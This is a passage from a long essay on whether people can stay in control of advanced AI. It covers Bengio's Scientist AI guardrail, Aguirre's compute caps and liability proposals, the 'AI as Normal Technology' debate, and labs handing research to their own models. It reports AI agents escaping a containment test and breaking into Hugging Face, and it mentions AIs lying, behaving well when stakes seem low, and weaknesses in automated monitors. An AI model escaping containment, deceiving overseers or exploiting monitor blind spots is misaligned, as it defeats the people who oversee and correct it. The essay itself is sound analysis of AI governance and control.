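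They argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical exchanges for each. If one predictor in 100 made the dangerous error in any given exchange, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a trained network's errors are often closely related. A predictor that wrongly rated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake, and the share might then be closer to one in 100.

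The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but experiments would have to show how large such accidents can be.

For the system to be safe, the exact posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this, because small increases in the risk of harm can add up. Fifty answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would all pass a limit of 0.5, but together they could multiply the odds by about 150. The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to push the answers in a particular direction. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it does not count hazards that do not appear in the data.

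The 2026 paper turns LawZero's informal proposal into definitions and a theorem, but reports no tests of a trained predictor. It specifies what the labelling of the data must achieve without giving a finished method. It also does not show that the predictor could match ordinary language models. The design rules out starting from one of those models, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments with that shortcut could be informative. They also propose a test that could prove them wrong, in which researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is.

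### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank might have a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 5 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance if the forecast is 90 per cent, because depositors would then withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that Scientist AI make predictions as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. This removes its opportunity to steer events, but a forecast may be wrong once people have read it. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and the scaffold looks for one that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. That seems sensible, but whoever writes the rules then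 helps decide whether the bank survives. People still set the goal, though they may not be the bank's depositors.

Bengio and colleagues use a simpler case to define when a predictor is not steering. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right matches the published forecast as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. A predictor with a hidden aim could bring the counter to +10 by forecasting a likely move right whenever it was below 10 and a likely move left whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. Their condition requires a predictor to treat futures alike if its starting assumptions and the past give no reason to distinguish them, so any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. This rules out steering to +10 from both sides, but it doesn't rule out steering to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.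 They require the training process to respect this symmetry, and concede that outsiders would find it hard to verify from a system's behaviour whether it does.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 proposal that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and feeding in the result. A short program could run this loop without a person. They rely on guardrails, security around the system and the law to prevent such misuse. The 2026 theorem does not cover agents that developers build around the predictor.

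Their other reply is that when people do need an agent, developers can put its goals in the scaffold, where auditors can read them, instead of in a network's weights. That would be better than an agent whose goals nobody can inspect, but the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have read its goal at any time and still did not see where it led. Companies that gain by dropping human approval may also gain by dropping the guardrail. Whether the predictor stays a tool therefore depends on who can get access to it and what the law lets them do with it.

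### What Aguirre would prohibit

Aguirre proposes laws for this purpose. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A system that lacks one of these may still do damage, but he thinks people can manage it. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* and the chapter after it give examples:

| System | What it lacks | Treatment |
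|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, no extra liability |
| Capable but limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower liability |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | Autonomy | Lower liability |
| AlphaGo | Autonomy and generality | Easiest to exempt |
| Full AGI | Nothing | Strict liability, and no licence without strong guarantees of safety |

Aguirre would limit computing power to prevent superintelligence. The computation behind any model's output, including its training, could total no more than 10^27 operations, and no model could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a system would reach the first limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. When he chose that limit, no existing system had used as much computation. He accepts that computing power is only a rough proxy for capability and that these limits might still permit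 a dangerous AGI.

Liability would therefore be the main deterrent to building AGI. Under ordinary fault-based rules, a hospital whose systems an AI had shut down might have to prove that the developer was careless, but under strict liability it would need to prove only that the AI caused the damage. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the system would be liable and they would have to divide the cost. An appendix in Keep the Future Human adds personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe enough. Judges could order dangerous projects to stop, and a licensing system would eventually take over much of the role of liability and the courts.

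This gives companies a strong reason not to turn an oracle into an agent, because the finished system would have all three properties. The computing limits alone would not stop them, since the loop that turns answers into actions needs little extra computing. But Aguirre acknowledges that liability takes effect only after the damage, and that no company could pay for a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts.

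Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that the remaining tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI. Biologists and doctors would still have powerful narrow systems, and companies could combine several components into a capable general system that people could monitor. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. He answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether people could manage even these tools. The tools could still help criminals, displace workers and manipulate their users.

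### Rival countries and cheaper computing

A country that kept to the limits would worry that its rivals might not. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China must each decide, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They could then sign an agreement with other countries that let each country check whether the others were complying. He concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technologies they strongly want.

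His case for enforcement rests on hardware, because advanced AI chips are scarce, while anyone can copy software across a border. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Chips could be built to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission, and several governments could share that authority. Timing a chip's signed reply to a message from a station would also show roughly where the chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the station. If these controls worked, people could stop an AI without relying on its own software to shut it down. But a country that learned to make comparable chips could leave the controls out.

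The limits would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the leading AI systems, after three years 10^27 operations would achieve what had once taken about 16 times as many (2.5^3). To hold capability constant, governments would by then have to lower the limit to about 6 × 10^25. The international agency described in Keep the Future Human could make these reductions, but each one would bring smaller computers and more businesses under its control. Aguirre presents the limits mainly as a way to gain time.

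Nobody knows where the limit should be. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed global treaty, treats this uncertainty as a reason to stop soon instead of going right up to the limit. The uncertainty may also make a treaty harder to agree on, because a government that thinks the danger is far off will see more to lose by stopping. So far no government has imposed a general limit of this kind.

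Bengio's and Aguirre's plans also conflict over computing power. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more of it, because training can then bring the system closer to the posterior. They also hope to use Scientist AI to build superintelligence safely. The agency Aguirre proposes could raise its limit on computing power for systems with provable guarantees of safety, but the 2026 theorem provides no such guarantee as long as nobody can calculate C or R.

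### People who always follow the oracle

Even if the limits hold and the most capable systems left are passive oracles, people might still do whatever the oracles' answers support. If an oracle forecasts better than anyone, a minister who rejects its forecasts on her own judgement will usually be wrong, like a doctor who overrules a much more accurate machine. She may therefore add nothing to decisions that still require her signature.

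People can follow good forecasts and still be in control. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast has still decided that she wants to stay dry. One test of control is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something else. Suppose that, for the same money, one policy would prevent 1,000 strokes and another would create 5,000 jobs. If ministers who care more about jobs choose the second policy, they have effective control, even if they never dispute a forecast. They have only nominal control if they also ask the oracle what they should care about and adopt its answer.

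Bengio's predictor offers some protection against this. Its data include contested moral claims only as things that particular people said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it would find moral truth. But the minister could replace a moral question with a factual one that serves nearly the same purpose, such as which policy she would, in ten years, be happier to have chosen. The council in Conitzer's story arrived at spaceships for ants by asking a similar question.

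Even a minister with firm aims of her own can't ask about a side effect she has never heard of. If she asks for the most important side effects, she faces Armstrong's problem of not knowing what a summary leaves out.

As with diagnostic AI, people can check an oracle's past predictions against what happened. This works well for questions that come up often and are answered soon. It is little help with a single 30-year reform, and people never find out what would have happened under the policies they rejected.

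To prevent deference, Aguirre would require "meaningful human control", in which people do not delegate important decisions to AI. Limits on computing can't enforce this, because a minister could still sign off on an AI's answer without thinking about it. In Bengio's design, people could list the loss of human judgement as a harm for the guardrail to prevent. But the guardrail compares releasing one answer with withholding it, and people would lose their judgement gradually, by relying on thousands of useful answers, none of which would noticeably raise the risk on its own.

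## AI as Normal Technology: the case that people will stay in charge

Bengio would keep people in control with a new kind of AI system, and Aguirre with new laws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can stay in charge without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They compare AI to electricity, and expect it to transform work over several decades while companies, regulators and professions adapt to it.

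### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control depends on power, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They see AI as another tool that adds to human power.

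Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual fear of losing control into two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power lets them act against human interests. Writers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems goals that people can accept. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining power.

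A program that can find security flaws in a bank's software has little power if it can only report them to the bank's engineers, but a great deal if it can also log in and change the bank's systems. The distinction between capability and power is useful because the bank decides how much power the program gets. But people tend to give more power to more capable systems. Once the program repairs flaws faster and better than the engineers, making it wait for them leaves the bank less secure.

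Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI complete larger tasks by itself "an ever-present temptation". They expect the risk of errors to keep companies from delegating too much. This is plausible while machines make mistakes that people would have caught, but if a machine makes fewer mistakes than its supervisors, fear of errors gives companies a reason to delegate more.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

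In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual concept of "superintelligence" as incoherent. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI, because people can use each improvement in AI to extend their own abilities.

People can hardly lose this comparison. Let M be the score that a machine gets alone, and T the best score that a person could get with the same machine. The person can always accept what the machine proposes, so

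T ≥ M

Gwern's proof that agents can match tools works the same way. People with AI can do at least as well as AI alone even when they contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine, so the pair plays about as well as the engine alone. People can also do worse than AI would allow them to, as doctors do when they wrongly overrule a better diagnostic system. So even if no AI ever beats people who have AI, those people may have only nominal control.

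The more substantial claim in "AI as Normal Technology" is that few real tasks reward fast calculation as chess does. The paper argues that in many other fields, unavoidable randomness limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to the limit. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

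Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.21, and nobody can expect to do better. A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22, which is barely worse, so even a brilliant machine would have little room to improve on a competent team.

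Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that he was assuming a biological view of human ability, which they reject. By human ability they mean what trained teams can do with tools, and they accept that the limit of human forecasting moves when, for example, polling improves.

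The answer clears up a misunderstanding but leaves the main disagreement open. The 70 per cent in the example is the best estimate from a particular set of information. A machine that used more of the available information, or found patterns in it that a human team would miss, might correctly put the chance at 90 per cent. So far the evidence on forecasting does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. By the Forecasting Research Institute's measure, language models have passed the median member of the public but still trail superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by about 20 per cent. If the institute's trend line holds, the models will catch up in mid-2027.

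The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In a controlled study from 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted earlier tests that only asked people whether they believed a claim, because participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, and the same objection applies to this study. But the question is important, because a supervisor whom an AI can talk into anything has little effective control over it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think control will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

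Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues against the idea of AGI. He calls it an "illusion" in the subtitle of his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). According to Georgia Tech, where he works, he found no agreed definition of the technology people fear and concluded that society shapes how far AI can go. He thinks AI experts understand the mechanisms but are poor at putting them in a social and historical context, and that the right policy depends on the application.

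Mueller's criticism counts against forecasts of an all-powerful machine, but one can ask whether AI outperforms people at every important task without defining general intelligence. The comparison can be made one task at a time, and the tasks include supervising machines. If machines did every task better, society would shape AI only as far as people's decisions still made a difference, and the two sides disagree about how much difference those decisions would make.

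### How fast organisations adopt AI

A new AI method affects society only after several slower steps. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are the method, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Society has fully adapted only when software is customized for each user.

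The last step can take decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still not visibly raised productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Farrell and Shalizi make a related criticism in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), arguing that AGI forecasters treat human institutions as impurities that the technology will dissolve.

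Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight Institute essay explains that the Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests partly because it used data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the model was relying on diagnoses that would come too late for a warning. Because such errors can be hard to spot in complex models, most systems that predict people's behaviour for important decisions still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

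Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey's estimate of the resulting gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, equivalent to a 25 per cent gain for each assisted hour.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish offering people a new capability from getting them to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a change in the product can sometimes remove a barrier quickly. Professional habits changed more slowly. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors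 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Even wide use of AI may have little effect on final results. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not causing delays, while bottlenecks such as regulation remain. They add that in law and scientific research, productivity gains can feed an arms race between competitors. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither is better off.

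This evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of economic change up to 2025. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and build safeguards, but it does not determine who will be in charge at the end. A company that hands AI one kind of decision each year for 20 years ends up with no more control than if it had handed over all 20 at once, unless it used the time to build better safeguards.

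Some of AI's dangers do not depend on its adoption. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the normal-technology argument about jobs, because unemployment was still below 5 per cent and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But he thought that AI's unforeseen risks could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without organisations adopting AI, but they would still prefer to strengthen society's defences.

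"AI as Normal Technology" counts a restriction as more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Aguirre's limits on computing power do at least the first two. The paper also objects that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, whereas Aguirre thinks advanced chips are one. Chips do limit who can build the largest systems today, but Aguirre expects the computing power needed for a given level of capability to fall each year, which would weaken the bottleneck.

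### Work that consists of controlling AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling the machines. This has already happened in factories, where people who once made things by hand now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying exactly what they want, which is already a large part of the work when someone orders custom software.

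A recent demonstration by Google gives this prediction some support. In May 2026 the company claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in computing fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that, by Google's own account, the prompt had grown to "many thousands of lines". If people wrote most of those lines, much of the work had shifted to specifying what the agents should build. Google did not release the prompt or explain how many attempts it took. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues also accepted that the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

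Controlling AI need not mean approving everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a requirement to approve each action usually turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe system without the requirement. This fits the trials of diagnostic AI and Gwern's argument about delay. They recommend methods that engineers already use for other complex systems. For an AI agent that pays a company's invoices, these might be:

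| Method | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Staff check a sample of past payments |
| Monitoring | Software alerts staff to unusual payments as they happen |
| Fail-safe | If the agent malfunctions, all payments wait |
| Circuit breaker | Payments stop once they pass a set daily total |
| Least privilege | The agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot add new ones or open the payroll |
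| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that the payment code never pays the same invoice twice |
| Reversible actions | The bank holds each payment for a day, so staff can cancel it |

Several of these methods work even if nobody understands how the agent makes its decisions. The daily limit, for example, holds however capable or dishonest the agent is, as long as the agent cannot change it.

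These controls also have different weaknesses, so a company needs more than one. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 invoices a month and staff check 100 of them at random. If 3 per cent of the payments are wrong, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of containing at least one of them. If only one payment is wrong, the chance is 100 in 2,000, or 5 per cent. Auditing therefore finds common faults but will probably miss a single disastrous one, which is what the daily limit is for. An audit also depends on staff recognising a mistake, which is easy with invoices but much harder with, say, a plan to reorganise the company.

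*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* claims that control of this kind "doesn't even seem particularly hard", even without alignment, or making a system's aims match those of its developer or user. That confidence is difficult to share after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI applied familiar methods badly. But if a leading AI company could not apply those methods reliably to its own agents, ordinary companies may struggle too.

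### The less capable already direct the more capable

Patients have authority over surgeons, boards over managers, and ministers over officials. These arrangements are better evidence than the history of electricity that AI systems would remain tools, because surgeons, unlike dynamos, make plans and judgements that the people instructing them could not make. How much we can learn from them about machines depends on why they work.

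Checks on experts work partly because experts have rivals. Suppose a surgeon recommends a needless operation to one patient in ten, and a second surgeon would repeat the mistake in a tenth of those cases. Both surgeons would then give the same bad advice to one patient in 100. If the second surgeon had the same training and would repeat eight mistakes in ten, that would rise to eight patients in 100. AI systems could also share mistakes, since two systems may have learned from much of the same text, and two copies of one system are likely to share most of its faults. Competing developers could still supply useful second opinions if somebody measured how often their systems fail together and kept them different enough to catch each other's mistakes.

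Experts also share many of their clients' interests. A surgeon knows what pain is, and officials live under the laws they draft, so a patient or minister can leave much unsaid. Language models have learned much of this common sense from human writing, but knowing what people want is different from having a stake in it. In other ways, human experts are harder to direct than AI advisers, which have no careers to protect or relatives to hire, though their developers may have trained them to sell subscriptions.

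The sanctions used on human managers apply to AI only indirectly. A manager who cheats the board may be fired or jailed, but nobody can fire or jail a program. People can punish the company behind it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this has worked for self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety results and the most commercial success. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. These are only a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media developed differently because it is hard to trace social harms to a particular product. An AI adviser's mistake in a 20-year business strategy would also be harder to trace than a car crash.

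Machines most clearly fail to meet the condition that supervisor and subordinate work at a similar pace. A minister can usually read an official's draft in time to change it, because both work at human speed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems and people keep overall control. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, the authorities introduced new circuit breakers.

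Pausing an automated system so that people can step in works when the pause is safe. A stock exchange can stop for five minutes with little harm, but a power grid has to keep balancing supply and demand while people decide what to do. "AI as Normal Technology" also leaves out military AI, where an opponent may exploit any pause, so its conclusions don't apply to the field where speed may matter most.

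AI systems are in some ways easier to supervise than people. Developers can make 1,000 copies of a system, put each through a different crisis and go back to an earlier version if the system does badly in use, which no board can do with a chief executive. They can also study the system's internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by AI an engineering problem, partly because developers have this access. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work.

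Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, is more worried. "We're catching our AIs lying", he told the New York Times in an interview quoted by Prospect. Both sides can cite that remark, since the systems lied and people caught them. But the number of lies people catch is a poor guide to how many they miss. A good record on minor tasks is also weak evidence of how a system will act on important ones if it can detect when the stakes are low.

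Even among people, those with the right to give orders often lack control. The sociologist Max Weber observed a century ago that a politician facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing an expert. Enron's directors could have dismissed any of its executives, but they approved deals between the company and partnerships that its own finance chief ran. The company's auditor, which also earned large consulting fees from it, did not stop the deals, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. The directors lacked information from anyone independent of the managers. A board would be in the same position if a single AI system both ran the company and wrote the reports on the company's performance.

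### Executives who defer to an oracle

Narayanan has himself described a future in which people might do little to supervise AI. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said in an interview that chief executives could come to rely on AI "oracles" for most or all of a company's big decisions. The post questions whether "normal technology" is a reasonable name for such a system.

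A minister who trusts an oracle's forecasts can still choose between preventing strokes and creating jobs. A chief executive often has less to decide, because the owners have already set the goal of making money. If the oracle chooses the products and acquisitions, and the executive approves whatever it proposes, her control is nominal and the oracle is a tool in name only.

Even if the manager has lost effective control, the shareholders might still have it, since they can read the accounts, compare the company with its competitors and switch to another oracle. But they could use that control only as far as they could judge the oracle's decisions from profits. Profits are a slow and unreliable measure of a merger, and they leave out most of the harm a company does to other people.

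If AI outperformed people at every important task, the prediction that people will increasingly work as controllers of AI would also be in doubt, because specifying, auditing and monitoring are tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control because, they argue, poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. But if machines were better at controlling machines, the same forces would replace the human controllers. The methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend already include language models that judge whether an action is safe, and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones. People could still choose the aims and set the limits, but in a society that no longer needed their work, they would have to insist on doing so for reasons other than profit.

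Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will outperform people at every important task. They argue that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including new ones. People would therefore still have work even if machines could one day do everything that people do now. This pattern has held for earlier machines, partly because a tractor could not learn the jobs that farm workers moved to. General AI systems might learn a new job before the displaced workers had finished retraining.

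*AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not know what would follow it. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

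Alexander considers self-improvement central to the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the machine, where a better design cannot remove them. A drug developer, for instance, would still need patients, time and a regulator's approval. But an AI laboratory faces fewer outside obstacles and can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as the model exists.

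## AI laboratories that hand research to their own models

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their research they now hand to their own models. Both companies said that people were still directing the work. One way to judge how far that is true is to split research into parts, as the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider did in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers to do the "routinizable work" that comes before an insight or a decision.

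Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, such as plotting graphs so that he could compare them. He also noted that people give computers steps to follow but give other people goals. He did not expect his division of labour between people and computers to be permanent. He thought it might last 10 years or 500, and that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does.

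### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's index of research automation uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

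Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gets worse at arithmetic during one stage of its training. At AL3 she might tell Claude which versions of the model to compare, look at the results and choose the next test. At AL4 she asks the question, Claude chooses and runs the comparisons, and she reads its explanation. She still sets the goal and judges the answer, but Claude now forms the hypotheses and makes many of the smaller judgements. She is giving the machine a goal instead of a list of steps, which Licklider thought people did only with each other.

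Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A bias toward high ratings that stayed the same every month would not explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. But newer models may write fuller reports of their own work, which could make them seem to have led more of it. People could test this by rating a random sample of the same tasks themselves. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

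The company supervises its agents mostly with other software. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of monitoring in place of approving every action, and nobody could read the output of 30,000 agents. But because software chooses the cases people see, they may never see a fault that it doesn't recognise. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would partly make up for this.

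Handing a quarter of the work to Claude has not made research twice as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it released in September, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is compatible with the index. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

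The index may not measure working time, and Claude presumably also speeds up some of the work it only collaborates on. Even so, who does the research can change a lot while its pace changes much less.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to Licklider's arrangement, since somebody has to define the task first. OpenAI adds that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and that they decide whether to expand, halt or release a system; they did pause some training that summer.

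By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a day to the count.

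Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The interventions suggest that researchers effectively controlled much of this work by steering it as it ran. OpenAI would have to report how many of the same tasks succeed when nobody intervenes to show that the steering mattered.

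OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This supports its statement about who sets priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A recommendation to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines. A better measure would be how often agents recommend a direction and how often researchers follow it.

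Some signs suggest that the choice of what to try next is moving from researchers to AI models. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If those sessions were typical and the steps were judged accurately, a researcher who kept to her own choice would now usually do worse than if she followed the model's. Anthropic said that people were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

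### Agents that could not tell when they had failed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide outside evidence on that kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and enough computing power for real experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

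The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas. The agents also fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried several ways of detecting a problem, failed, and argued that no such method could work, a conclusion that one of the human authors called "a huge leap".

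The agents received feedback from AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. The agents had taken over part of the work of forming hypotheses, but judging what would count as an answer was still left to people. The reviewing program may have been a good judge, or it may reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two bad papers are not enough to tell which.

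Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor are both on the core team, and some of the team's members disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, neither paper came close to being accepted, and a second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. A more serious limit is that the companies have since built better models than the ones used in the experiment.

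Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. Agents already do well when a program can score the result, such as how quickly a small model trains. If laboratories can advance mostly by improving such scores, they may hand much of their research to agents before agents can judge a paper. People would still have to choose scores that measure what they want, which was the difficulty with Wiener's bottle factory.

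### Twice as many changes to check

Even when people keep the right to evaluate results, they may not have the time. Software developers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, slightly more than double the 21.2 in early 2025.

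If the hours available for reviewing each developer's work stay fixed, the time for each change falls to

1 / 2.09 ≈ 48 per cent

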